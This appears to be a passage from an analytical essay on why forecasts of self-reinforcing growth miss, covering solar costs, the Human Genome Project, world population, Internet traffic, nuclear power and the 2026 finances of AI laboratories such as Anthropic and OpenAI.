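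Sterman discarded 37 of his 48 games because of errors in the record sheets, which left 44 players. They were probably the more careful ones, so discarding the other games seems unlikely to have exaggerated the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the range and likelihood of customer orders, and the swings in orders still grew along the chain, so uncertainty about what customers will do doesn't fully explain the problem.

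People may do better with practice. Fu and Gonzalez had people play the beer game repeatedly and found that their performance improved significantly. But a beer game session takes an hour and a half, and the players soon see the effects of their orders. Someone who publishes a twenty-year forecast may retire before it turns out to be wrong. Sterman makes a similar point about real industries, where learning can take longer than a manager stays in the job.

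### Why the assumption survives in organisations

A small firm can usually treat its surroundings as fixed. Sterman tested this by programming a computer to order machines the way his average participant did. In the full model, capacity swung up and down as it had for the participants. When he cut the link from the firm's orders to total demand, as if the firm were too small to affect the market, the same ordering rule restored balance quickly and without swings. A company that buys a tiny share of the world's solar panels can likewise take their price as given. The assumption fails when someone applies it to the whole world, which has no surroundings to treat as fixed.

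Budgets are another reason planners hold resources fixed. A research agency often knows its grant for the next few years and can't assume a larger one. A manager who promises results that depend on money parliament has not yet approved risks other people's jobs. It is therefore reasonable for a manager to plan only what she can do with the resources she has. Her plan becomes a fixed-resource forecast when other people read it as a prediction.

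Modellers also have a technical reason to fix costs in advance. Many energy models search for the cheapest way to meet demand, and this is easier when each technology's future costs are already set, because the problem then has one lowest cost. When building more solar panels makes later panels cheaper, there may be several plans that are each cheaper than any similar plan, such as building a great many panels or hardly any. A standard search can stop at one that isn't the cheapest overall. Setting costs in advance avoids this problem but removes the feedback loop. Modellers often also limit how far costs can fall and how fast an industry can grow.

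The results have been poor for solar. In 2022 Rupert Way and his colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none exceeded 6 per cent, but the actual fall was about 15 per cent a year. Over the decade, the average projection would have left costs at 77 per cent of their starting level and the fastest at a little over half, but costs fell to about 20 per cent. If the errors were independent, at least a few of the projections should have been too optimistic, so the models probably shared an assumption that kept projected costs too high.

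Official scenarios can hold resources fixed by definition, as the IEA's do when they hold policy constant. A forecaster may also prefer to forecast too low rather than too high. Suppose each gigawatt of overestimation embarrasses her three times as much as a gigawatt of underestimation. Raising her forecast by one gigawatt adds three units of embarrassment if the outcome is lower and removes one if it is higher, so she benefits from raising it only while the chance of a lower outcome is below a quarter. She will therefore publish the 25th percentile of what she privately expects. If her central estimate is 300 GW and she gives two-to-one odds that the truth lies within a factor of 1.65 of it, she publishes about 214 GW.

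That bias is noticeable, but it is far too small to explain a forecast that is off by a factor of seven. Forecasters can also have the opposite incentive, for example when a company is looking for investors. It is hard to test how much caution matters, because a timid forecaster and one who sincerely expects little growth publish the same number. Modelling assumptions seem the more likely cause of large misses like solar's.

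### What happened in the Human Genome Project

The planners of the Human Genome Project counted on better technology from the start. The project began in October 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in fifteen years for about three billion dollars. Reading one letter then cost several dollars, so the whole budget would not have covered the sequence. The first five-year plan aimed to lower the cost to 50 cents a letter, which would bring the sequence to about half the budget. Kurzweil says that the project's critics extrapolated from slow early progress and that annual doublings proved the planners right, which is partly true.

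The planners of the Human Genome Project also put off most of the sequencing on purpose. In the early years, laboratories mainly mapped the chromosomes and worked on their methods. By the autumn of 1998, after eight years, they had finished only about 5 per cent of the sequence. At that average rate, the rest would have taken about another 150 years. If the finished share had doubled every year from then on, it would have reached 100 per cent in a little over four years, early in 2003. The project announced completion in April 2003.

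So Kurzweil's rule would have worked very well in 1998, but progress was far from a steady doubling. Over about fifteen months in 1999 and 2000, the share of the genome covered by at least a rough draft rose from about 10 to more than 90 per cent. The laboratories then spent almost three years filling gaps and correcting errors.

Resources did not stay fixed either. American public funding rose from less than 90 million dollars in 1990 to about 360 million in 2000, though not all of it went on sequencing. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the parent company of the leading maker of sequencing machines announced a private rival, soon named Celera, that planned to finish in three years. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, promptly doubled its support for the public effort, and the American agencies moved their deadline from 2005 to 2003. Both sides received new machines that automatically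 sorted DNA fragments in thin glass tubes.

A company that earned money from sequencing machines used some of it to speed up sequencing, which was a feedback loop of sorts. But most of the money came from outside the loop, and the public effort expanded partly because it had a competitor. It is hard to say how much of the final speedup came from better machines and how much from having more of them.

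The best-known objections to the project around 1990 were that it would take money from smaller laboratories and that much of the DNA seemed to do nothing. Critics who said that existing machines were too slow were right, and the planners agreed with them. The planners themselves are a better example of underestimation. In 1998 they set a goal for 2003 of 500 million finished letters a year, at no more than 25 cents each. By late 2002 the laboratories could finish more than 1,400 million a year at less than 9 cents each. The planners expected rapid progress and still underestimated output nearly threefold, although a goal that somebody has to meet is naturally more modest than a best guess.

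### Do statistical trends forecast better?

One alternative is to leave resources out and extrapolate the trend in cost or performance. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Jessika Trancik and their colleagues compared several formulas for this, using at least ten years of consistent cost and production data from each of 62 industries, ranging from beer and aluminium to aircraft and solar cells. MIT News reported that they used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data up to some past date and checking it against what followed. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, performed best. Moore's law, generalized to mean that cost falls by a constant percentage every year, was close behind.

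The two laws nearly tied because they give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially, as it did in most of these industries. Their forecasts differ when production stops growing. In the imaginary solar industry of the previous section, unit cost fell to 38 per cent of its starting level in ten years when sales grew exponentially. Someone who extends that trend predicts 38 per cent again whatever happens to sales, but Wright's law gives 64 per cent if annual sales stay flat.

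This makes Wright's law more informative but harder to use. Someone testing it on past data can look up how much an industry produced, but a forecaster has to guess future production. If she guesses that sales will stay level, she repeats the fixed-resource error in her production figures. Forecasters using Moore's law don't need this guess because they assume that whatever drove past progress will continue. They make the error of extending a growth rate without asking what sustains it, but this has often been harmless because the inputs did continue.

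How far off should one expect such a forecast to be? In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked this out by treating the cost of a technology as a random walk around a falling trend, and tested the result by hindcasting 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost, τ years ahead, is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a year's random deviation and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future random deviations, which add up. The second comes from error in the estimated trend and grows with the square of the forecast horizon. With K at 15 per cent and twenty years of data, the typical error is a factor of 1.8 after ten years and 2.6 after twenty. With five years of data, it is a factor of 2.3 after ten years. Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets one year's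 deviation affect the next, which widens the range further.

A trend forecast should therefore state a wide margin of error and use a rate that fits the technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated yearly improvement for 1,757 fields of technology covering about 97 per cent of American patents. The rates run from 1.9 per cent for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 per cent for some network software. Most are predictions based on how central a field's patents are in the citation network, because researchers had measured performance directly in only about 30 fields. But the rates vary so widely that forecasters can't safely assume a new technology will behave like computer chips.

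Singh and colleagues also defend the exponential against the S-curve. Their review of earlier work found that the flattening was often specific to one firm or one component, and that the technology as a whole kept improving over longer periods. However, the evidence is biased toward continued improvement. A series that contains only record-setting products cannot go down. People also keep decades of records on technologies that go on improving, so most of these data sets would omit a technology that stalled early and disappeared.

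Holding resources fixed would do no harm if progress hardly depended on effort, and there is some evidence for this. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Magee and others in which performance improved exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, and they take this to suggest that Moore's law does not depend on effort. But patents are a rough measure of effort, and a field can benefit from inventions patented elsewhere. For chips, at least, the 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues counted is better evidence than patent numbers.

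The solar record could not show how much of the fall in cost came from production. Data from the Second World War are more useful here, because governments ordered weapons to win the war and not because weapons had become cheap. As Singh and colleagues report, Lafond and others found in 2020 that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of American military products. If that holds elsewhere, a learning curve that attributes the whole fall to production has an exponent about twice as large as it should be, and so overstates what more production would achieve. But war production is a special case, because factories worked under pressure and money was no great obstacle.

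Experts have not clearly done better than these formulas. In 2021 Jing Meng and her colleagues checked expert and statistical forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The statistical forecasts were generally closer, but both kinds usually predicted less progress than occurred. The researchers suggested that policy and markets had changed the whole energy sector in ways that a model fitted to earlier data could not reflect. Six technologies from one sector, in a decade of unusually strong support, are not enough to conclude that formulas generally beat experts or that both always underestimate progress.

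Way and his colleagues used the same statistical approach to forecast the cost of the energy transition, and found that a fast transition would probably be cheaper than continuing with fossil fuels. Their forecasts rest on a track record, which the older projections lacked. But they still choose how quickly the world builds each technology and use Wright's law to calculate the cost, so the method cannot predict whether the building will happen.

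To anticipate a slowdown, a forecaster has to ask what continued growth would require. If solar installations had kept growing by 40 per cent a year from 2025, the world would be adding about 3,400 GW a year by 2030. Each year's new panels would supply more than a tenth of the world's present electricity demand, but demand has lately been growing by only about 3 per cent a year. Most of the new power would have to displace existing plants or find entirely new uses, and somebody would have to pay for the batteries and grids. A forecaster who did this calculation in 2025 would have had good reason to expect a slowdown, but could not have said which year it would come.

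## When have forecasts of self-feeding growth been too high?

Forecasts that rely on a feedback loop can be as far off as those that ignore one. The oldest case is human population growth. A larger population has more potential inventors, and inventions such as better ploughs let the same land feed more people. This loop operated for most of history. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois projected it forward, and their formula gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

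### More people, more ideas, more food

The world's population doubled faster and faster until the late twentieth century. By Forethought's round figures, it took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, then 660 years to reach 800 million, 140 years to reach 1.6 billion, 60 to reach 3.2 billion in 1960, and another 40 to reach 6.4 billion.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives this pattern from two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that an invention costs no more to make if more people use it. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. The second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus: when technology improves, the population grows until income per person is back at its old level. Land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the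 one before. If land accounts for a third of output, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people. Together these assumptions give

dN/dt = cN²

where N is the population and c is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to the population itself, so growth is hyperbolic. In the terms of the research equation, λ is 1, β is 0 and η is 3, which puts the loop far above the threshold for acceleration. If inventing got harder, with β at 1, the growth rate would still rise in proportion to N^(2/3).

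Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people. It averaged 0.037 per cent from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. The early figures are rough guesses from archaeology, but random errors in them should hide the pattern rather than create it. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Kremer admits that another cause might explain the same figures, though it would have had to speed up in the same way.

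Kremer found a better test in regions that were cut off from each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If ideas come from people, the larger regions should have advanced faster. In 1500 the Old World, with 84 million square kilometres of land, had the most advanced technology and almost five people per square kilometre. The Americas, with 38 million square kilometres, had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, but only 0.36 people per square kilometre by his low estimate. Australia, with under 8 million square kilometres, was inhabited by hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On nearby Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

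Kremer gives a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by luck. That is suggestive at best, because larger regions also had more plants and animals worth domesticating. But it is evidence about causes, which a curve of world population cannot provide.

### A date for infinity

The three researchers of 1960 were the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may overcome more of the dangers that limit its growth. They fitted a formula to 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ:

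N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. In this formula, the population roughly doubles each time the years left until late 2026 halve. The formula matched the estimates to within about 7 per cent, and the researchers gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. Kremer's figures give nearly the same date. If the growth rate rises by half a percentage point for each billion people, a population of 3 billion in 1960 becomes infinite in about 67 years, around 2027.

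| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Late 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's population forecasts were slightly too low. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) estimates that they became too high in about 1993. The population growth rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and by the mid-1970s it had dropped below the rate the formula required. A forecaster who compared growth rates could therefore have seen that the formula was failing almost twenty years before one who compared population sizes.

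The formula also had to fail for a biological reason. Demographers objected at the time that the population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. The real limit on growth is much lower. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America with very large families, grew by about 4 per cent a year in the early twentieth century, close to the fastest natural growth on record. The formula required 4 per cent for the whole world by 2002, so even with unlimited food it could not have held much beyond then.

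The loop broke at the link from better technology to more people. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the population boom came mainly from falling death rates among children. Those rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Education, paid work and contraception also gave women more say in how many children they had. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the average number of births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3, and the United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

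In Kremer's fuller model, the population cannot adjust instantly, so income per person gradually rises as technology improves faster, and richer parents then choose smaller families. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, the growth that the loop produced weakened the link from technology to population. The link from people to ideas may be as strong as ever.

Spears says there was never any reason to expect such fast growth to continue. That seems right about 1960, when specialists already understood why deaths were falling, but it gives the formula too little credit as a description of the past. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Besides making a prediction, the researchers wanted people to halve the birth rate. Like the IEA's scenarios, their date showed what would follow if present behaviour continued.

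### Internet traffic: a brief spurt that became a growth rate

In the late 1990s, many investors and network companies believed that Internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* quotes the chairman of London's main Internet exchange, who said the exchange's traffic was growing at that rate, and a former head of the American telecommunications regulator, who put the doubling time at 90 days. The assumed feedback loop was that faster networks make new uses possible, the new uses bring in traffic, and the traffic pays for still faster networks.

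Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, showed in *Internet growth* that traffic could not have doubled every three months for long. At the end of 1994, the main long-distance network in the United States carried about 15 terabytes a month. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold every year, so by the end of 2000 it would have grown 17-million-fold. Even with 500 million users, each would have been sending or receiving 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and were online for less than an hour a day.

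Internet traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but before and after that it doubled roughly once a year. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that it grew from about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 four years later, a 13- to 23-fold increase. A forecaster who assumed that traffic would keep doubling every three months would have predicted a 65,000-fold increase.

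A Swiss university network provides a direct test of the assumed loop. In December 1998 its managers tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic grew faster for a short time and then returned to its usual growth rate. Between 1996 and 2001, capacity grew by 165 per cent a year and traffic by 88 per cent, so the share of the link in use fell by about four-fifths. More capacity allowed traffic to grow but did not make it grow as fast as capacity. Odlyzko found similar patterns in other networks. People also take time to change their habits, and he estimated that most new Internet products still needed about a decade to become widespread.

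The false figure survived because hardly anyone could check it. CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet, points out that there were no real data after the government-funded main network shut down in 1995, because private providers kept their figures to themselves. For a few years, investors who believed in a feedback loop supplied the money that the growth itself was supposed to earn. Companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and several of them, including WorldCom, later went bankrupt.

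Some people in the same industry underestimated growth instead. Cable owners sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts, although a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need eight times as much capacity after three years.

### Nuclear power: when experience did not lower the cost

In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast that the world would have between 3,600 and 5,000 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The world had about 60 GW at the end of 1974 and about 350 GW in 2000, so even the low end of the forecast was about ten times the actual figure. The forecast was too high even though it assumed that growth would slow to 17 or 18 per cent a year, from roughly 30 per cent a year over the previous decade.

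Forecasters expected a loop much like the one in solar power, in which experience and larger, more standardised plants would make nuclear reactors cheaper. In the 1960s the American manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse tried to start it by selling complete plants at fixed prices, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Forecasters also expected electricity use to keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, as it had for decades. At that rate, the world would have used about six times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1973. Growth slowed after the oil crisis, and the world used only about two and a half times as much.

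Weak demand therefore explains a factor of about two and a half. The remaining factor of four or more arose because nuclear plants won a much smaller share of the market than the agency expected. In the United States, construction times rose from around six years for early plants to more than ten for those that opened in the 1980s. This was ruinous when interest rates were high, since at 10 per cent a dollar borrowed at the start of construction grows to a debt of 1.61 dollars after five years and 3.14 after twelve. Regulators demanded changes to half-built reactors, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, local opponents went to court, and utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors.

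Nuclear power had problems besides opposition. In 2010 Arnulf Grübler, who studies how technologies spread, estimated that French reactors also became more expensive as the country built more of them, even though France had one national utility, standard designs and a government that pushed construction through. Later official accounts showed a smaller rise, but the loop required a steep fall in costs.

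Slow construction also slows learning. A solar factory makes thousands of panels a day, so its engineers can correct a mistake in the next batch. American utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any in operation, and many were already under construction by the time builders found the faults in the first ones. Even if builders had learned a great deal from each finished plant, each round of the feedback loop would have taken most of a decade.

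### Computers and electricity: the wrong starting point

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the Internet was using about 8 per cent of American electricity, and computers of all kinds about 13 per cent. They thought the digital economy could be using half of the country's supply within a decade. They described a plausible loop in which more computers would create more Internet traffic, which would require more servers, network equipment and chip factories, and all this would attract more users.

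Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues checked Huber and Mills's estimate one type of equipment at a time and cut the Internet's share of American electricity from 8 per cent to about 1. For example, Huber and Mills had allowed about 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, but a typical computer and screen used about 150. A fuller count in 2001 found that office and network equipment used 2 per cent of American electricity, or 3 per cent with telephone equipment and electronics factories included.

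Most of the error was therefore in the starting figure. A rise from 13 per cent to 50 is nearly fourfold, and the same growth from the correct 3 per cent would have led to about 12. Even that would probably have been too high, because flat screens, laptops and sleep modes reduced the power that each machine used. American data centres, which house most of the Internet's servers, used about 2 per cent of the country's electricity in 2010 and more than 4 per cent in 2023. The number of computers did grow very quickly, but forecasting their electricity use also requires forecasting their efficiency.

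### How loops weaken

In nuclear power, demand was the first link in the loop to weaken. A shortage of people or materials first raises their price instead. If a research budget doubles while engineers' salaries rise by half, the budget buys only a third more engineering. Money still flows around the loop, but much of it goes to higher pay for the same work.

Shortages can be sudden, as Rieber describes in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. The price of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat, and companies that had set their own prices expecting storage to keep getting cheaper got into trouble.

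Physical limits usually take effect more gradually. For about twenty years, makers of standard computer memory quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Even an industry that knows its technology well can miss such a limit. In 2002 the chip industry's official roadmap projected that processor speeds would keep growing exponentially until 2016, but the growth stopped in 2004.

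### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The usual equation for an S-curve is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the level, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is r(1 − N/K), so at 5 per cent of the ceiling it has fallen by only a twentieth. Suppose a technology started out growing by 40 per cent a year and has now reached a level of 5, and that an analyst measures its current growth as 38 per cent, give or take two points. If the true figure is 38, the ceiling is 100. If it is 36, the ceiling is 50, and if it is 40, the data show no ceiling at all.

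At a level of 50, growth has fallen to 20 per cent, and the same margin of error puts the ceiling between 91 and 111. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but it is available only about seven years later, after the technology has grown tenfold. Even this estimate assumes the analyst knows the initial growth rate exactly and the ceiling never moves.

Ceilings on growth do move. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed fitted an S-curve to US census data and found that the population would level off at 197 million. The population passed that number in the late 1960s and is now about 340 million. Like von Foerster's curve, theirs fitted the past very well, but its forecast was too low rather than too high.

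The limits of an input can be easier to calculate than the limits of the technology. Suppose an input takes 1 per cent of the economy and spending on it triples every year. If the economy stood still, its share would be 3, 9, 27 and 81 per cent after one, two, three and four years, and would pass 100 per cent after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, spending on the input would equal the whole economy after 4.3 years, so ordinary economic growth would barely delay the limit. Spending would have to slow well before then, since people also need food and housing. If they were willing to devote at most 10 per cent of the economy to the input, the tripling would have to end after about two years. This calculation gives only the latest date by which the trend must end. The limit also applies only to spending, not to the technology itself. If the input's price halved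 every year, the quantity bought would grow sixfold while spending tripled, and it could keep growing after spending levelled off.

### Are such forecasts usually too low?

Solar power grew to seven times its forecast, while nuclear power reached at most a tenth of its forecast. Anyone can choose examples to show that forecasts are too low or too high, and people tend to choose technologies that succeeded. Suppose forecasts for 1,000 technologies are right on average but typically miss by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors in the logarithm of the outcome are normally distributed, the ten technologies that most outgrow their forecasts will do so by a factor of about 19 on average. These ten are likely to become famous, and a book about them would show a large, consistent underestimate that does not exist across all 1,000.

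Studies of large sets of forecasts avoid part of this problem. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed the higher success rate to steady improvement in the underlying technologies. In *Megamistakes* (1989), Steven Schnaars examined forecasts of growing markets from the business press of the 1960s and 1970s. He found that most had failed, usually because the forecasters were too impressed by a technology to ask whether customers wanted to pay for it.

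These studies have their own selection problem. A list of expected inventions can hardly show that people expected too little, because inventions nobody foresaw are not on it. Magazines also prefer to print bold forecasts over dull ones. The large data sets on technology costs have the opposite bias, because they mostly leave out early failures.

Forecasts of a quantity are a fairer test because they can be too high or too low. In 2002 Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Koomey reviewed forecasts from the 1970s of how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Nearly all were too high, some by about a factor of two. But the forecasts were all of a single outcome, and the forecasters shared the assumption that energy use would keep pace with the economy, so dozens of forecasts amount to little more than one mistake. The same caution applies to the 2,905 projections of solar costs that were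 all too high. No study of this kind covers a random sample of technologies, so it is unclear whether forecasts of fast-growing technologies are too low on average.

Kurzweil tried hard to avoid underestimating technological growth, and many of the predictions he published in 1999 for 2019 were too optimistic. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, had volunteers judge about 100 of the predictions, and they rated roughly a quarter as true or mostly true and two-thirds as false or mostly false. Many of the failures concerned habits and institutions, such as the prediction that people would rarely use paper books. But Kurzweil was also too optimistic about hardware, where his method should have worked best. He expected a computer costing 4,000 dollars, in 1999 prices, to perform 20 million billion calculations per second. In 2019, the graphics cards that this money could buy were about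 300 times slower than he predicted at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though the gap was smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use.

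## How do money, chips and staff feed the growth of AI?

In AI's economic feedback loop, more capable systems bring in revenue and attract investors, and this money pays for the chips, data centres and staff that make the next systems more capable. AI companies finance much of their growth by spending investors' money on demand they expect to come later, as the companies that laid too much optical fibre did in the late 1990s. But AI companies' revenue is also growing very fast.

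Cunningham and colleagues collected growth rates for this loop in September 2026. The computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At the leading AI laboratories, staff grows two- to threefold a year and revenue about threefold. A feedback loop would produce similar growth rates, but so would investors raising every budget at once. Each link in the loop therefore needs separate evidence.

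### From better systems to revenue

The best revenue figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue as 41 million dollars in 2023, 386 million in 2024 and 4.59 billion in 2025. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports 33.2 billion dollars for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier.

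Anthropic's revenue growth slowed during those nine months. Revenue rose from about 4.7 billion dollars in the first quarter to 11.6 billion in the second, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and to 17 billion in the third, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. That is a 2.5-fold increase followed by a 1.5-fold increase. Even the slower pace would more than quadruple revenue in a year. The slowdown may not mean that demand weakened, because Anthropic has also been short of computers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

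OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not published its accounts, and estimates of its revenue have been unreliable. They are all annualised, meaning that revenue from a shorter period was scaled up to a full year. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reports that OpenAI's finance chief gave a figure of more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, and that unnamed people gave one of more than $40 billion in August 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) cites a September report that put the figure at almost $70 billion, also based on unnamed sources.

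That last number was wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts the September figure at about 50 billion dollars and explains that investors had applied OpenAI's reported growth of 70 per cent to August's 40 billion. That growth was measured from the start of July, when annualised revenue must have been about 29 billion. If the corrected figure is right, OpenAI's revenue has grown about 3.4-fold a year since the end of 2025, close to the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for the industry.

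It is less clear how long customers will keep paying more. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) notes that many large clients have no long-term contract, so they could cut or stop their spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than companies charge for them. That leaves room for revenue to grow, but competition may keep prices low.

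### From money to chips and staff

The AI laboratories do not own most of the chips they use. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of them rent computers to other firms, including the laboratories. Their capital spending, mainly on data centres and the equipment inside them, has repeatedly exceeded expectations. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their average forecast for the year's spending from about 485 to 730 billion dollars, according to The Next Web (2026).

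This capital spending grows by about 70 per cent a year, much faster than the cash from the five companies' operations, which grows by about 23 per cent, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by The Decoder. In June, Epoch AI projected that the spending would overtake this cash in the third quarter of 2026. By then the five had raised 255 billion dollars from shares and bonds that year, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

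Much of the companies' own cash comes from advertising, online shopping and ordinary software. These businesses would mostly keep growing even if AI stopped improving, so the profits they put into AI come largely from outside AI's feedback loop. A forecast made in 2022 would have missed this money whether it assumed fixed resources or counted only AI's own sales.

Epoch AI has updated the figure for chips since Cunningham and colleagues used it. The 3.3-fold rate is the average growth in total computing power since 2022, so it includes an exceptional surge in 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported how much computing power was added each quarter. These additions grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If they continue at that rate, growth in the total will also settle at 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown,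 but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and notes that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was between two product generations.

Even 2.5-fold growth outpaces capital spending, which rises only 1.7-fold a year. The difference must come from chips that do more per dollar and from companies shifting their budgets towards AI. The shift in budgets will end, since no company can spend more than its whole budget on AI.

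The staff figures are older. The two- to threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues report covers 2022 to 2025 and includes employees who do no research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a much lower estimate for OpenAI, 1.6-fold a year. On either estimate, laboratories have added chips faster than people in most years, so each researcher has more computing power to work with.

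| Part of the loop | Growth | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of AI laboratories | About 3-fold a year | To 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic's revenue | 13-fold in a year | First nine months of 2026 | Moran, from company accounts |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | 2.5-fold in nine months | To September 2026 | Business Today, unaudited |
| Capital spending of five cloud companies | 1.7-fold a year | Trend to mid-2026 | The Decoder, from Epoch AI |
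| New AI computing capacity | 2.5-fold a year | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Staff of AI laboratories | 2- to 3-fold a year | 2022–2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Compute for training the largest language models | 5-fold a year | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |

In the last row, compute means the total number of calculations used to train a model. It has grown faster than the world's stock of chips, which is possible only while the largest training runs use a growing share of those chips or run for longer.

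### Money earned and money advanced

Anthropic's revenue has grown to cover almost all of its operating expenses. It covered only 11 per cent of them in 2024, when investors paid for the rest, 36 per cent in 2025 and 96 per cent in the first half of 2026. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. It spent 1.60 dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2025, but only 55 cents in the first half of 2026. Its revenue has grown much faster than its compute costs since April, when Axios described compute as a structural problem for such companies because every new customer adds to those costs.

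But operating expenses cover only the computers that Anthropic already uses, and it has promised to pay for many more. The Korea Times reports 518 billion dollars of obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the coming year. PYMNTS spreads the same sum over "the years ahead", which is much more plausible for a company that spent about 14 billion dollars on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Even over several years, Anthropic can't meet these obligations from its present revenue, so its suppliers and investors are relying on future growth.

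Investment can grow faster than revenue because it depends on the revenue investors expect. Suppose investors give a laboratory a tenth of the annual revenue they expect it to earn three years from now. It earns 5 billion dollars this year, and they expect revenue to double every year, so they predict 40 billion and invest 4 billion. Next year revenue doubles to 10 billion, and they start to expect it to triple every year. They now predict 270 billion and invest 27 billion, almost seven times as much as the year before.

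Funding can fall just as quickly by the same arithmetic. In the third year revenue triples to 30 billion dollars, but investors now expect it to grow by only 50 per cent a year. They forecast revenue of about 100 billion and advance 10 billion. New funding has fallen by more than 60 per cent, although the laboratory has met every expectation.

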